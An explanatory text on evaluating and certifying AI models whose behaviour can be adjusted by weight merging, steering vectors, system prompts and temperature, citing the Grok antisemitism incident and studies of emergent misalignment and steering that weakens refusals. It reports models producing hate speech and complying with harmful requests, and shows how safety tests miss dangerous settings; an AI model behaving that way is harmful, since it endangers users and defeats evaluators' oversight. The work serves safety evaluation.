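# Evaluating and certifying AI models whose behaviour can be adjusted

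## Adjustable models and what it means to evaluate one

An adjustable AI model has behaviour that people can change after its main training. A developer can blend its weights (the numbers that training produces) with those of another model, or add a steering vector to its internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. A business that builds a product on the model can write a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Users can often choose how random the replies are or how long the model reasons before answering. Each of these is a dial, an adjustable input that stays in force across many requests. Evaluating such a model means finding out how often it fails under the settings people may choose. Certifying it means stating that the failure rate stays within an agreed limit for named settings, and giving the assumptions behind that statement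 and the probability that it is wrong.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users publicly on X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code upstream of the bot, which reactivated obsolete instructions. The change stayed live for 16 hours, according to a company statement (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Sixteen US senators later wrote to Musk that the bot had repeated one neo-Nazi trope over 100 times within an hour (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Colleagues Demand Answers about Grok's Blatant Antisemitic Language on X*, 2025).

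xAI looked for the cause by ablation, which here means removing parts of the instructions and watching what changes. It blamed three lines. One told the bot to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI concluded, they led the bot to put an engaging reply ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, hate speech included. None of the three lines asks for antisemitism.

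In August the company's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, gave members of Congress a fuller account in a letter that Jewish Insider obtained. Lim wrote that nobody had altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, that the fault was in the bot's "integration layer on X", and that other services running on the same model were unaffected. Lim also wrote that xAI runs "extensive evaluations" before any update. If that account is right, an evaluator who tested Grok through one of those other services on 8 July would have correctly found no fault, but that result would have been no use to people reading the bot's posts on X.

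Musk was less sure that the instructions alone were to blame. On 10 July he spoke of a "system prompt regression", as News From The States reported. Two days later, in a post that Maginative reproduced, he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt without solving the problem, because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The two explanations are compatible, because the failure came from the combination of instructions and model. The same instructions might have produced nothing worse than rude jokes from a different model, and the same model apparently behaved acceptably elsewhere without them. This rests on xAI's word, though, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* pointed out that outsiders have no detailed documentation of how the company controls the model.

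Reading the instructions would not have settled the matter either. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes another edit, made before the scandal, in which xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect ones if it could substantiate them. The repaired prompt that The Decoder examined still contained a similar line. xAI therefore kept one instruction that invited political incorrectness and removed another as a cause of the problem, and it needed experiments to decide which one to remove.

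Companies with extensive testing have missed problems caused by smaller changes. In spring 2026 Anthropic investigated complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, and published the findings in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The causes included a lower default for reasoning effort and a new line in the system prompt that capped the length of replies. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm from that line, but scores later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

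In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) express the general point as an equation, B = f(M, S, C), where deployed behaviour B depends on the model's weights M, the scaffolding S around them (prompt, memory, tools, interface) and the context C of users, task and oversight. They imagine two medical assistants with identical weights. Asked about a drug interaction, one answers immediately, while the other asks for the patient's history, medications and allergies before answering. No test of the weights alone can distinguish the two. In an experiment with three models and four scaffolds, Vishwarupe and colleagues also found that a prompt written to make answers easier to check raised one model's score to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another's. The experiment covered only 180 transcripts,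 but even one such case shows that an evaluator cannot measure a prompt's effect on one model and assume it will be the same on another.

### Configurations, risk and the safe region

A configuration, written c, is a choice of one value for every dial, such as the mixture of weights, steering strength, system prompt and temperature. The configuration space is the set of all configurations that a deployment permits. On 7 July 2025 Grok's bot changed configuration, evidently to one that xAI had not meant to permit.

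The risk of a configuration is the probability

R(c) = Pr(the output fails the test, given that the model is set to c and the prompt comes from the distribution D).

Chance affects an evaluation in two ways. The prompt is drawn at random from D, which might be a sample of ordinary customer questions or a collection of requests for dangerous help. The output is usually random too, because most deployed models choose each next word at random, favouring the more probable ones. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports experiments that gave models the same harmful prompts under several random seeds and temperatures. For about a quarter of the prompts, the model refused on some runs and complied on others. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the reference verdict 98.7% of the time when the model always chose the most likely word, and 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0. A single reply is therefore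 a noisy measure of how the model treats a prompt.

The definition of R(c) includes the test as well as the prompts, so a value means little unless the evaluator states both. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same test questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and scores on most benchmarks differed by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points. Gringras attributes the gap to the measurement rather than to any change in the models, because the two forms need different scoring methods.

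The tolerance τ is the highest risk an evaluator will accept. The evaluator chooses it, and a sensible choice depends on how much harm a failure would do. A failure rate that is acceptable for clumsy phrasing would be far too high for instructions on making a nerve agent. The safe region is the set of configurations whose risk is at or below the tolerance, {c : R(c) ≤ τ}. "Safe" is used only in this narrow sense here. If τ is 1%, a configuration with a risk of exactly 1% counts as safe, even though it will fail about 10,000 times in a million requests.

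### Who turns the dials

Several parties control the model's settings. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes Anthropic's arrangement as a "layered system". Operators, the businesses that build on the model, adjust its behaviour within bounds that Anthropic sets, and users adjust it further within bounds that operators set. An operator may give users permissions up to its own level. OpenAI's approach is similar. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. Among the defaults, tone may shift with the conversation, but a departure from objectivity requires an explicit instruction. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully match it. The documents help an evaluator draw the boundary of the configuration space, but they do not establish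 R(c) for the configurations inside it.

How hard a setting is to evaluate depends on who controls it. Developers can list their own settings, and the evaluator can test each one. System prompts are harder to test because thousands of businesses write them, often long after the evaluation has finished. A user who wants a forbidden answer may try settings until one works, so the model's behaviour at the average setting is little guide to what that user will get. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can change every setting to any value, including mixing weights and steering strengths that no product would offer. They are not restricted to a permitted range, and a certificate for that range does not cover the model's behaviour outside it.

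Ordinary users mostly keep the default settings, so whoever chooses the defaults in effect chooses the settings for most of them. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, it added notices and a selector so that people could raise it again, but most stayed on the new default.

### An example assistant

The worked examples throughout use one invented assistant with three continuous dials. The mixing weight λ sets how much of each of two parent models goes into the combined model, the steering strength α multiplies a steering vector before it is added to the activations, and the temperature controls how random the choice of words is. Each dial has a permitted range of 0 to 1. The assistant also has ten permitted system prompts.

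Three continuous dials allow infinitely many configurations, so an evaluator has to choose which values to test. Dividing each dial's range into five equal intervals and taking the midpoints gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The fourth dial is a choice of ten prompts, which brings the total to 5 × 5 × 5 × 10 = 1,250 configurations. At 1,000 test prompts per configuration, the evaluator has to generate and grade 1.25 million outputs. A fifth dial with five values would multiply that number by five.

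### Four claims about safety

"We tested it and it is safe" can mean at least four things. Suppose the tolerated risk is 1% and the grid has 1,250 configurations. Of these, 1,249, including the default, each have a risk of 0.1%, and the other has a risk of 60%.

| Claim | Formal statement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The default configuration is safe | R(c₀) ≤ τ, where c₀ is the default | True: the risk is 0.1% |
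| The average risk is low | The mean of R(c) is at most τ | True: the mean is 0.15% |
| Few configurations are unsafe | R(c) > τ for only a small share of configurations | True: 1 in 1,250, or 0.08% |
| No configuration is unsafe | R(c) ≤ τ for every c | False: one has a risk of 60% |

The mean is (1,249 × 0.1% + 60%) ÷ 1,250, which is far below the tolerance because the bad configuration is only one of 1,250. The mean could rule out an unsafe configuration on this grid only if it were no higher than 1% ÷ 1,250, or one failure in 125,000 outputs.

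A grid can have a low average risk but many unsafe configurations, or a high average risk but few unsafe ones. If half the configurations have a risk of 1.5% and the other half 0.3%, the average is 0.9%, which is within tolerance, but 625 configurations are unsafe. If instead 25 configurations fail 90% of the time and the rest fail 0.1% of the time, only 2% of the grid is unsafe, but the average is 1.9%, nearly twice the tolerance.

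Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Gringras ran a larger study of 60,112 scored evaluations, in which six models answered directly and inside three kinds of scaffold. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into pieces, sends them to separate model calls and combines the replies. On questions that test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Those changes average to a gain of one point, which describes neither model. Some of the change may come from the test, since map-reduce removed the answer options from most of the pieces it sent out. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

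The 0.15% above weights every configuration equally, but some may receive more traffic than others. If 30% of requests run through the bad configuration, the risk per request is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 0.1%, or about 18%. In the extreme case, one configuration handles all the traffic, as happened when a faulty prompt, one of many xAI might have used, governed Grok on X for 16 hours.

The weaker claims are still useful. The default claim covers the many people who never change the settings, and an average weighted by real traffic predicts the total number of failures. But where someone can deliberately choose the configuration, only the claim that no configuration is unsafe gives protection, and that claim is by far the hardest to establish.

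Even a perfect result on all 1,250 grid points would not establish that the assistant is safe at every setting, because its dials also take the values in between. Suppose the assistant turns dangerous when the steering strength is between 0.55 and 0.65. The nearest grid points are at 0.5 and 0.7, so it would still pass every test. To rule out such a band, the evaluator needs a reason to believe that risk cannot rise and fall again that quickly between neighbouring points. A finer grid would have smaller gaps, but even with ten intervals per dial, a dangerous band just under 0.1 wide could fit between two neighbouring values. That grid would already have 10,000 configurations and, at 1,000 prompts each, ten million outputs to grade.

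## Mixing the weights of several models

The example assistant's mixing weight, λ, changes the model itself rather than its instructions. A language model consists of a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations and a list of weights, often billions of them. If two models have the same arrangement, their lists line up entry by entry, and anyone who holds both can blend them:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁.

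Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights of the two parents. Setting λ to 0 gives the first parent and setting it to 1 gives the second. At 0.3, each weight in the merged model is 70% of the first parent's value plus 30% of the second's. Blending requires no training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than either parent.

Companies use merging in commercial products. Cohere merged specialist models while building Command A, its model for businesses, and calls merging "a coarse operation" in *Command A* (2025). A little more training after the merge raised many scores to the specialists' level or higher. That training changes the weights again, so a safety test done before it does not cover the finished product.

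### Task vectors, adapters and rewarded soups

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on narrower data. The change it makes to the weights, τ = θ₁ − θ₀, is called a task vector, and the blend above equals θ₀ + λτ. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) showed that developers can subtract a task vector from a base model, or add several to get a model that handles several tasks. They choose λ by testing different values on data held back from training. If each vector has its own λ, merging eight models gives developers eight values to adjust.

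Many developers fine-tune only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen base model. Multiplying the adapter by λ weakens or strengthens its contribution, and developers can blend two adapters for the same base the way they blend two full models.

Mixing can also set the balance between competing goals. Developers often train a model to maximise a reward, a score that stands in for what people want, such as how complete or factual a summary is. To offer many balances between two rewards, they ordinarily have to train a separate model for each balance. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) instead trained one model per reward from a shared starting point and blended the weights, so λ can be chosen after training. On two summarisation tasks with the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA, blends of two models achieved slightly worse trade-offs than separately trained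 models on one task and slightly better ones on the other. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys later work, including Personalized Soups, which fits the mixture to an individual's preferences.

Rame and colleagues rely on a working hypothesis that matters a great deal for evaluation. For every reward, they suppose, the merged model scores at least as well as the weighted average of its parents' scores. Suppose one of the rewards were the share of prompts on which a model passes a safety test. The hypothesis would then give

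R(λ) ≤ (1 − λ)R(0) + λR(1),

and an evaluator could test the two parents and know that no mixture was riskier than the worse one. But the proof covers only a simplified case, with quadratic rewards and parents whose weights are close together, and the language experiments scored summaries, forum answers, film reviews and the helpfulness of an assistant. Whether safety tests obey the inequality is a separate question.

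### Why the models in between work at all

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a network that performs badly. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, does not change what a network computes. Separately trained networks end up with their units in unrelated orders, so averaging combines units that do different jobs. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep the order they inherited, and Song and Zheng give this as the main reason merging works for language models.

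The usual way to describe such a pair is linear mode connectivity. Let ℓ be the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its data. Two models are linearly connected if, for every λ between 0 and 1,

ℓ(θ(λ)) ≤ max(ℓ(θ₀), ℓ(θ₁)) + ε

for some small ε. There is also a bound for the midpoint. If K limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, the midpoint's loss exceeds the average of the parents' losses by at most K/8 times the squared distance between them. Halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter, so short fine-tuning runs tend to merge well. Distance is not the only thing that counts. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) reports that merging image classifiers succeeds when their fine-tuning updates point in similar directions and fails when the updates conflict.

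*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) applies the same guarantee to blends of an "Instruct" model, which answers directly, and a "Thinking" model, which reasons first. The guarantee covers only loss, so it does not ensure that the blend behaves at least as well as its worse parent. A model that always picks the most likely word will begin with a refusal if refusing is slightly more probable than complying. A small change in λ can move the probability of refusing from 51% to 49%, with almost no effect on the loss, and turn a refusal into compliance. If many prompts switch at about the same λ, risk rises steeply even though the loss changes smoothly.

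### Beyond λ = 1

The formula allows values of λ above 1 or below 0. A λ of 1.5 adds one and a half times the change that fine-tuning made, and a negative λ pushes the base in the opposite direction. Someone with the weights might hope that a λ above 1 would produce a model even better trained than the fine-tuned parent.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tried this with Google's Gemma-3-12B in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. The instruction-tuned version, further trained to follow requests and behave acceptably, scored 77.1% on IFEval, a test of obeying explicit instructions. The score was 75.4% at λ = 1.1, 58.8% at 1.5 and 10.4% at 2.0. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.8% to 0.6%.

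These tests measured ability, but on a safety test a broken model can look safe. *CORAM* (2026) compares two variants of a merging method on 250 harmless prompts. An automatic classifier marked 24 of one variant's replies as refusals and 137 of the other's. Some of those 137 were not refusals. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the second variant produced fragments of Chinese, Cyrillic and symbols, which the classifier counted as a refusal. On harmful prompts, the same mistake would lower the measured risk. An evaluator testing extreme values of λ therefore needs to check that the replies make sense before counting refusals.

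### A sweep from base to instruction-tuned model

Within the ordinary range, Hu and colleagues measured safety at nine mixtures for each of two model families, Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. λ = 0 is the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and λ = 1 is the instruction-tuned version. They blended the weights along an arc rather than a straight line, although straight-line blends of Gemma gave nearly the same results on their other tests.

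The researchers were interested in intermediate mixtures because instruction tuning makes models overconfident, and mixing some of the base model back in reduces this. At λ = 0.4, Gemma answered 44.3% of the questions correctly on a broad knowledge test, more than either the base model or the instruction-tuned model. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy was less than half that of the instruction-tuned model. A developer could reasonably choose that setting for reasons unrelated to safety.

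The two safety tests were ToxiGen, a hate speech test where a higher score is safer, and WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge where a lower score is safer.

| λ | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
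| 0.4 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

WMDP scores stayed within about four points for each model family. ToxiGen scores changed much more, mostly near the instruction-tuned end. Gemma gained 43.2 points between the base and the instruction-tuned model, 28.2 of them after λ = 0.9, and Qwen gained nothing until then. At λ = 0.9, the merges scored 58.2 for Gemma and 58.1 for Qwen, more than 20 points below the weighted averages of their parents' scores (82.1 and 80.6), so the inequality behind rewarded soups fails on this test.

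The sweep does not show whether the last 28 points come gradually or all at once between 0.9 and 1. Testing only the settings on the example assistant's grid, which stops at 0.9, would miss them. An evaluator who tested only the instruction-tuned parent would make a more dangerous mistake, because the result would not hold even for a model with 10% of the base mixed in.

Hu and colleagues describe the ToxiGen curve as toxicity in generated text, but it may not measure that. They ran their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, and in its standard ToxiGen task a model classifies given statements as hateful or not. A model that gave the same answer every time would get a constant score, which may be why Gemma stays within 0.1 points of 43.2 over half the range. If they used that task, the curve measures the ability to recognise hate speech, and the tendency to write hate speech could follow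 a different curve.

### Is the base model a floor?

Hu and colleagues conclude that a merge of a base model and its instruction-tuned version is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", but results in their own table contradict this. All nine Qwen merges score 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma merges answer more WMDP questions correctly than either parent does. The differences are small and the table has no error bars, so any one of them could be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation when all nine merges of a model differ in the same direction, although neighbouring merges are similar models answering the same questions, so the nine results are not independent. The results do not show that merging made these models dangerous, but they do not support the claim that a merge is inherently at least as safe as its base model.

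The other half of the argument, that a merge adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model, depends on the base being able to do everything harmful that the merge can do. The base Gemma scores 19.4% on following instructions. The merge at λ = 0.9 scores 76.2%, almost level with the instruction-tuned model, but has only about a third of the ToxiGen improvement. A model that follows instructions well but has lost part of its safety training could be more useful to a malicious person than a base model that mostly continues whatever text it receives. Neither safety test measures whether the merged model complies with harmful requests, so the sweep does not settle this. A business that replaces an instruction-tuned model with a merge also has to compare the two, and the merge is plainly worse on ToxiGen.

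No such floor exists for parents in general, because a network's layers multiply one another's results. For example, a toy network might output the product of its two weights, w₁w₂, and fail a test when that output exceeds 0.2. If one parent has weights (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), both output 0 and pass. Their blend has weights (1 − λ, λ) and outputs λ(1 − λ). This reaches 0.25 at the midpoint, and the blend fails when λ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Real networks are not linear in their weights either. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced image models with their best linear approximations and found that adding task vectors then worked significantly less well. Song and Zheng warn that merged language models may show unsafe behaviour that neither parent has.

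### When one parent is less safe

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) started with models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice. Such models also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, a side effect known as emergent misalignment. They mixed in a harmless adapter, scaled to the same size, and measured how much of this broader misalignment remained. For a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, harmless shares of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% left 78%, 62%, 37%, 10% and 1% of the original rate, respectively. If the rate had fallen in proportion to the harmless share, an equal mix would have left 50%. The rate fell at every step, and fastest between shares of 20% and 40%, with no single sudden drop.

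How much harm merging removed depended on the test. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the merge, the model kept only 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its bad medical advice. An evaluator who asked only general questions would see most of the problem disappear and miss the remaining bad medical advice, which the model had been trained to give. The result also depended on which adapters were merged. When both had the broad misalignment, the merged model kept 83% to 96% of it at every mixture tested. Without the rescaling, one strongly aligned adapter removed both kinds of harm at a share of only 10%, so the same λ can have very different effects on different pairs. All of these merges used adapters. A language model graded the results, and a second model and a human grader mostly agreed with it.

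The size of the weight changes made in training explains part of the difference between pairs. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two small Gemma models in equal parts. One refused 88.0% of adversarial harmful prompts, and the other, trained to grade how harmful a prompt is, refused 0.8%. The average is 44.4%, but four merging methods produced models that refused between 81% and 85%. Training for refusal had changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much as training for grading had, so the nominally equal mixture was mostly the refusing model. When they retrained the refusing model on less data, it refused 77.0% by itself, and the merged models refused between 29.2% and 69.2%, depending on the method. A certificate for a mixing weight therefore has to name the merging method as well as λ.

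When both parent models have had safety training, safety can change more gradually between them. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) describes the success rate of attacks falling slowly as the weights move from a weakly protected model to a better protected one. In *AsFT* (2025), Llama-2-7B stayed safe over a wide range along the line between its aligned and unaligned versions, but lost its safety quickly in other directions. Gemma and Qwen lost most of their ToxiGen gains within a tenth of the distance along a similar line, so an evaluator cannot predict behaviour from the direction alone. *M2A* (2026) reports discontinuous changes in behaviour as the mixture of an agent model and a reasoning model varies.

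### Predicting mixtures from a few tests

If risk followed a simple curve, an evaluator could measure a few mixtures and calculate the rest. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, tried this with eight fine-tuned models at once. They measured each model alone and every pair in equal parts, 36 tests in all, and fitted a quadratic formula to the scores. With two parents the formula is a parabola through three points:

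M(λ) = (1 − λ)(1 − 2λ)M₀ + λ(2λ − 1)M₁ + 4λ(1 − λ)M½,

where M₀ and M₁ are the parents' scores and M½ is the score of the equal mixture.

Across 150 new mixtures of Gemma-2-9B models, the formula predicted the average of five kinds of score with a mean error of 1.9 points. Safety, measured as the share of harmful requests refused, had the largest error, 9.2 points. The formula still ranked mixtures by safety well, which is enough for choosing between them but not for certifying one. For the mixture that looked best overall, it predicted a refusal rate of 96.0%, but the measured rate was 84.4%. If every reply that is not a refusal counts as a failure, the measured failure rate was nearly four times the predicted one.

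The same parabolic fit is less accurate on the Gemma-3 sweep. Fitted to the ToxiGen scores at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1, it predicts 74.3 at λ = 0.9, where the measured score was 58.2. The real curve stays flat for half its length and then rises sharply at the end. A parabola cannot take that shape, and three measurements are too few to reveal it.

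## Steering vectors and their strength

The example assistant's second dial, the steering strength α, changes the numbers that the model computes as it reads and writes, without changing the weights. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called its activations, and the next layer works from that list. The final list determines how probable each possible next token is. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer. The developer can set a different strength for each request.

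### Building a vector and adding it

To build a vector for joy, a developer collects joyful texts and other texts, runs the model on both sets and records the activations at one layer. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (mean activations on the joyful texts) − (mean activations on the others).

Whatever the two sets have in common mostly cancels out, and the difference points from "other" towards "joyful". When the model is in use, steering replaces the activations h at that layer:

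h ← h + αv.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, with averages of (3, 1) on joyful texts and (1, 1) on the others. The steering vector is the difference, (2, 0), and at α = 0.5 a token with activations (0.5, 4) moves to (1.5, 4). A negative α moves activations in the opposite direction and should suppress the trait.

Researchers choose the contrasting examples in different ways. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) used a language model to write 500 replies showing the trait, and contrasted them with either 500 replies showing its opposite or 500 pieces of arbitrary text. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions, each answered once with the letter of the option that shows the trait and once with the other letter. Developers also have to decide which layer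 to steer, and whether to add the vector at every token or only at the last one.

The strength α has no natural unit. A vector twice as long needs half the α to produce the same change, and published experiments use anything from 0.2 to over 1,000. Strengths from different experiments are therefore comparable only if the model, vector and layer are the same.

### How behaviour changes with α

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what α does in a simplified language model. A concept in this model is a set of tokens, each context contains tokens from one concept only, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Real language is messier, but the simplification allows exact results. Their assumptions imply that steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor and then rescales so that the total is 1:

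p_α(z) = p(z) e^{αM(z)} / Σ p(z′) e^{αM(z′)}.

Here p(z) is the probability of token z without steering. M(z), the token's log-odds, is its average log probability after the positive examples minus its average log probability after the negative ones. Tokens more typical of the positive examples have a higher M.

Take a vocabulary of three words, "table" with M = 0, "glad" with M = 1 and "ecstatic" with M = 2, and steer towards joy:

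| α | table | glad | ecstatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% |

The probability of "glad" rises to about 32% near α = 2.25 and then falls, even though "glad" is a joyful word and the steering is towards joy. A token's probability rises only while its M is above the average M of the tokens the model is currently likely to write. That average increases with α and passes the M of one token after another, until only the tokens with the highest M are still gaining probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token's probability rises and then falls in this way, and that it peaks at a lower α for tokens outside the target concept than for tokens inside it.

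The combined probability of the two joyful words, which represents the concept as a whole, rises throughout in an S-shaped curve, from 10% to 26%, 57%, 87% and over 99%. The curve is nearly straight for only a short distance from α = 0. Extending its initial slope to α = 2 would predict 30%, about half the true figure.

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the loss that training minimises, and for small α it increases by approximately

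½ Var(M) α²,

where Var(M) is the variance of the log-odds among the tokens the model would ordinarily produce, averaged over contexts. The formula has no term in α alone, because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum and small steps in either direction cost little. Doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the damage.

At large α, real networks behave differently from the simplified model. They rescale their activations inside each layer and again before choosing a token, so once αv is much larger than everything else, the output depends only on the direction of v and not on the prompt. The cross-entropy therefore stops rising.

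Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models, with twelve traits and topics. The probabilities of single tokens showed the predicted bump. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, was U-shaped around zero steering strength and flat at large strengths in either direction. The share of replies showing the trait mostly followed the S-curve, but in some cases punctuation marks became the most probable tokens and the trait faded from the text. An evaluator can expect these general shapes, but the theory does not give the strengths at which a particular model's curves will bend or level off, or at which the model will break down.

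### Dangerous in the middle of the range

Risk can change with steering strength in a different way from the trait being steered. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and built a vector from the difference between its activations before and after this training. They added the vector to the original model and asked it 313 harmful questions unrelated to code. A language model graded whether each reply was both harmful and coherent.

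The share of such replies was 0.32% at α = 1, 37.38% at α = 2.5, 12.78% at α = 3 and 0% at α = 5. Only four of the model's 313 replies at α = 5 were coherent enough to count, so the 0% is not evidence that it had become safe again. With a tolerance of 1%, an evaluator who tested only α = 1 and α = 5 would pass the model at both strengths and miss the dangerous behaviour between them.

The vector came from a model trained to do something bad, so the height of the peak can't be generalised to ordinary vectors, but any score that counts only coherent harm will eventually fall when the text breaks down. Gibberish can also distort a count of refusals, as it did with one of the merged models, so the evaluator has to report coherence alongside the failure rate. Strength alone does not identify the configuration. In the same study's main experiment, Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful replies to 23.3%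 of the same questions at α = 3, nearly twice the rate in the sweep, presumably because other steering settings differed.

### Effects on everything else

In *Evaluating feature steering*, an early Anthropic study of side effects from 2024, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues varied the strength of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed related to social bias. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, found by a second network that breaks the activations into parts that each tend to appear with a particular subject. Between −5 and 5 on their scale, they could change bias scores with little loss of ability. Outside that range, ability fell until the model was unusable. Even within the range, a feature's name was a poor guide to its effects. For example, a feature active in discussions of gender bias also changed the score for age bias.

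*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) made a much larger comparison. It tested 23 ways of changing behaviour on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, mostly steering methods, with prompting and fine-tuning for comparison. The study used 500 target concepts, cut to 50 for the resource-intensive tests. Each adjustable method had its own list of strengths, usually fourteen values from 0.2 to 5. At every strength, the researchers measured how clearly the concept appeared in the replies, along with eleven side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and the handling of harmful requests.

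Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a written instruction did also caused more damage on average. The table compares three methods on the smaller model, each at the strength with the best overall score. All figures are changes on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Strength | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, four other languages |
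|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | fixed | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR, a trained vector that adapts to each token | 2.0 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Plain difference of averages | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The plain vector, the kind described above, did badly here. In English, it reduced relevance nearly as much as it increased expression of the concept. In the other languages, the concept increased by almost the same amount, but the loss of relevance was about twice as large. An evaluator who tested only whether the concept appeared would have concluded that the vector transferred well to Chinese and Korean.

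Yang and colleagues also average the eleven side effects into one score, which is 0.11 for A-PSR on the smaller model, meaning an average loss of 11% of each test's range. That score could come from a modest loss on every test, or from a total loss on one test, which adds 0.09 to the average, and very small losses on the other ten. The methods' rankings varied from test to test, more so on the smaller model than on the larger one. The average is useful for comparing methods, but a safety claim needs the score for each test.

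A small amount of steering sometimes works better than none. At low strengths, some vectors improved scores on unrelated tests, including a broad knowledge test, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The side effects therefore depend on the direction of steering as well as its strength, so an evaluator cannot estimate the effect of −0.5 from a test at 0.5.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three small models to refuse less, make fewer factual errors or show less bias, then measured all the other behaviours in a set of 18 datasets covering nine areas. Three of the five steering methods they used have an adjustable strength. For these, they searched whole-number strengths from −3 to 3 and a range of layers. They discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount,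 and kept the remaining setting that worked best on the target behaviour. The other two methods remove a direction from the activations completely, so they have no strength to vary.

Reasoning changed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Social behaviours such as flattery and prolonging conversations changed the most, with losses of up to 76%. Steering against factual errors shifted one model's political answers 28% to the left and another's 25% to the right. Without the limit on changes to ordinary prompts, average side effects often more than doubled. Siu and colleagues report results only for the selected settings, so their results show how far side effects can spread but not the strength at which each one begins.

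Steering can make a model less safe even when the developer's aim is harmless. In one experiment, they steered Llama-3.1-8B to stick to the facts in the text it was given, using a version of the method that switches on only for relevant prompts. The model still began answering some harmful requests.

### Harmless aims and weaker refusals
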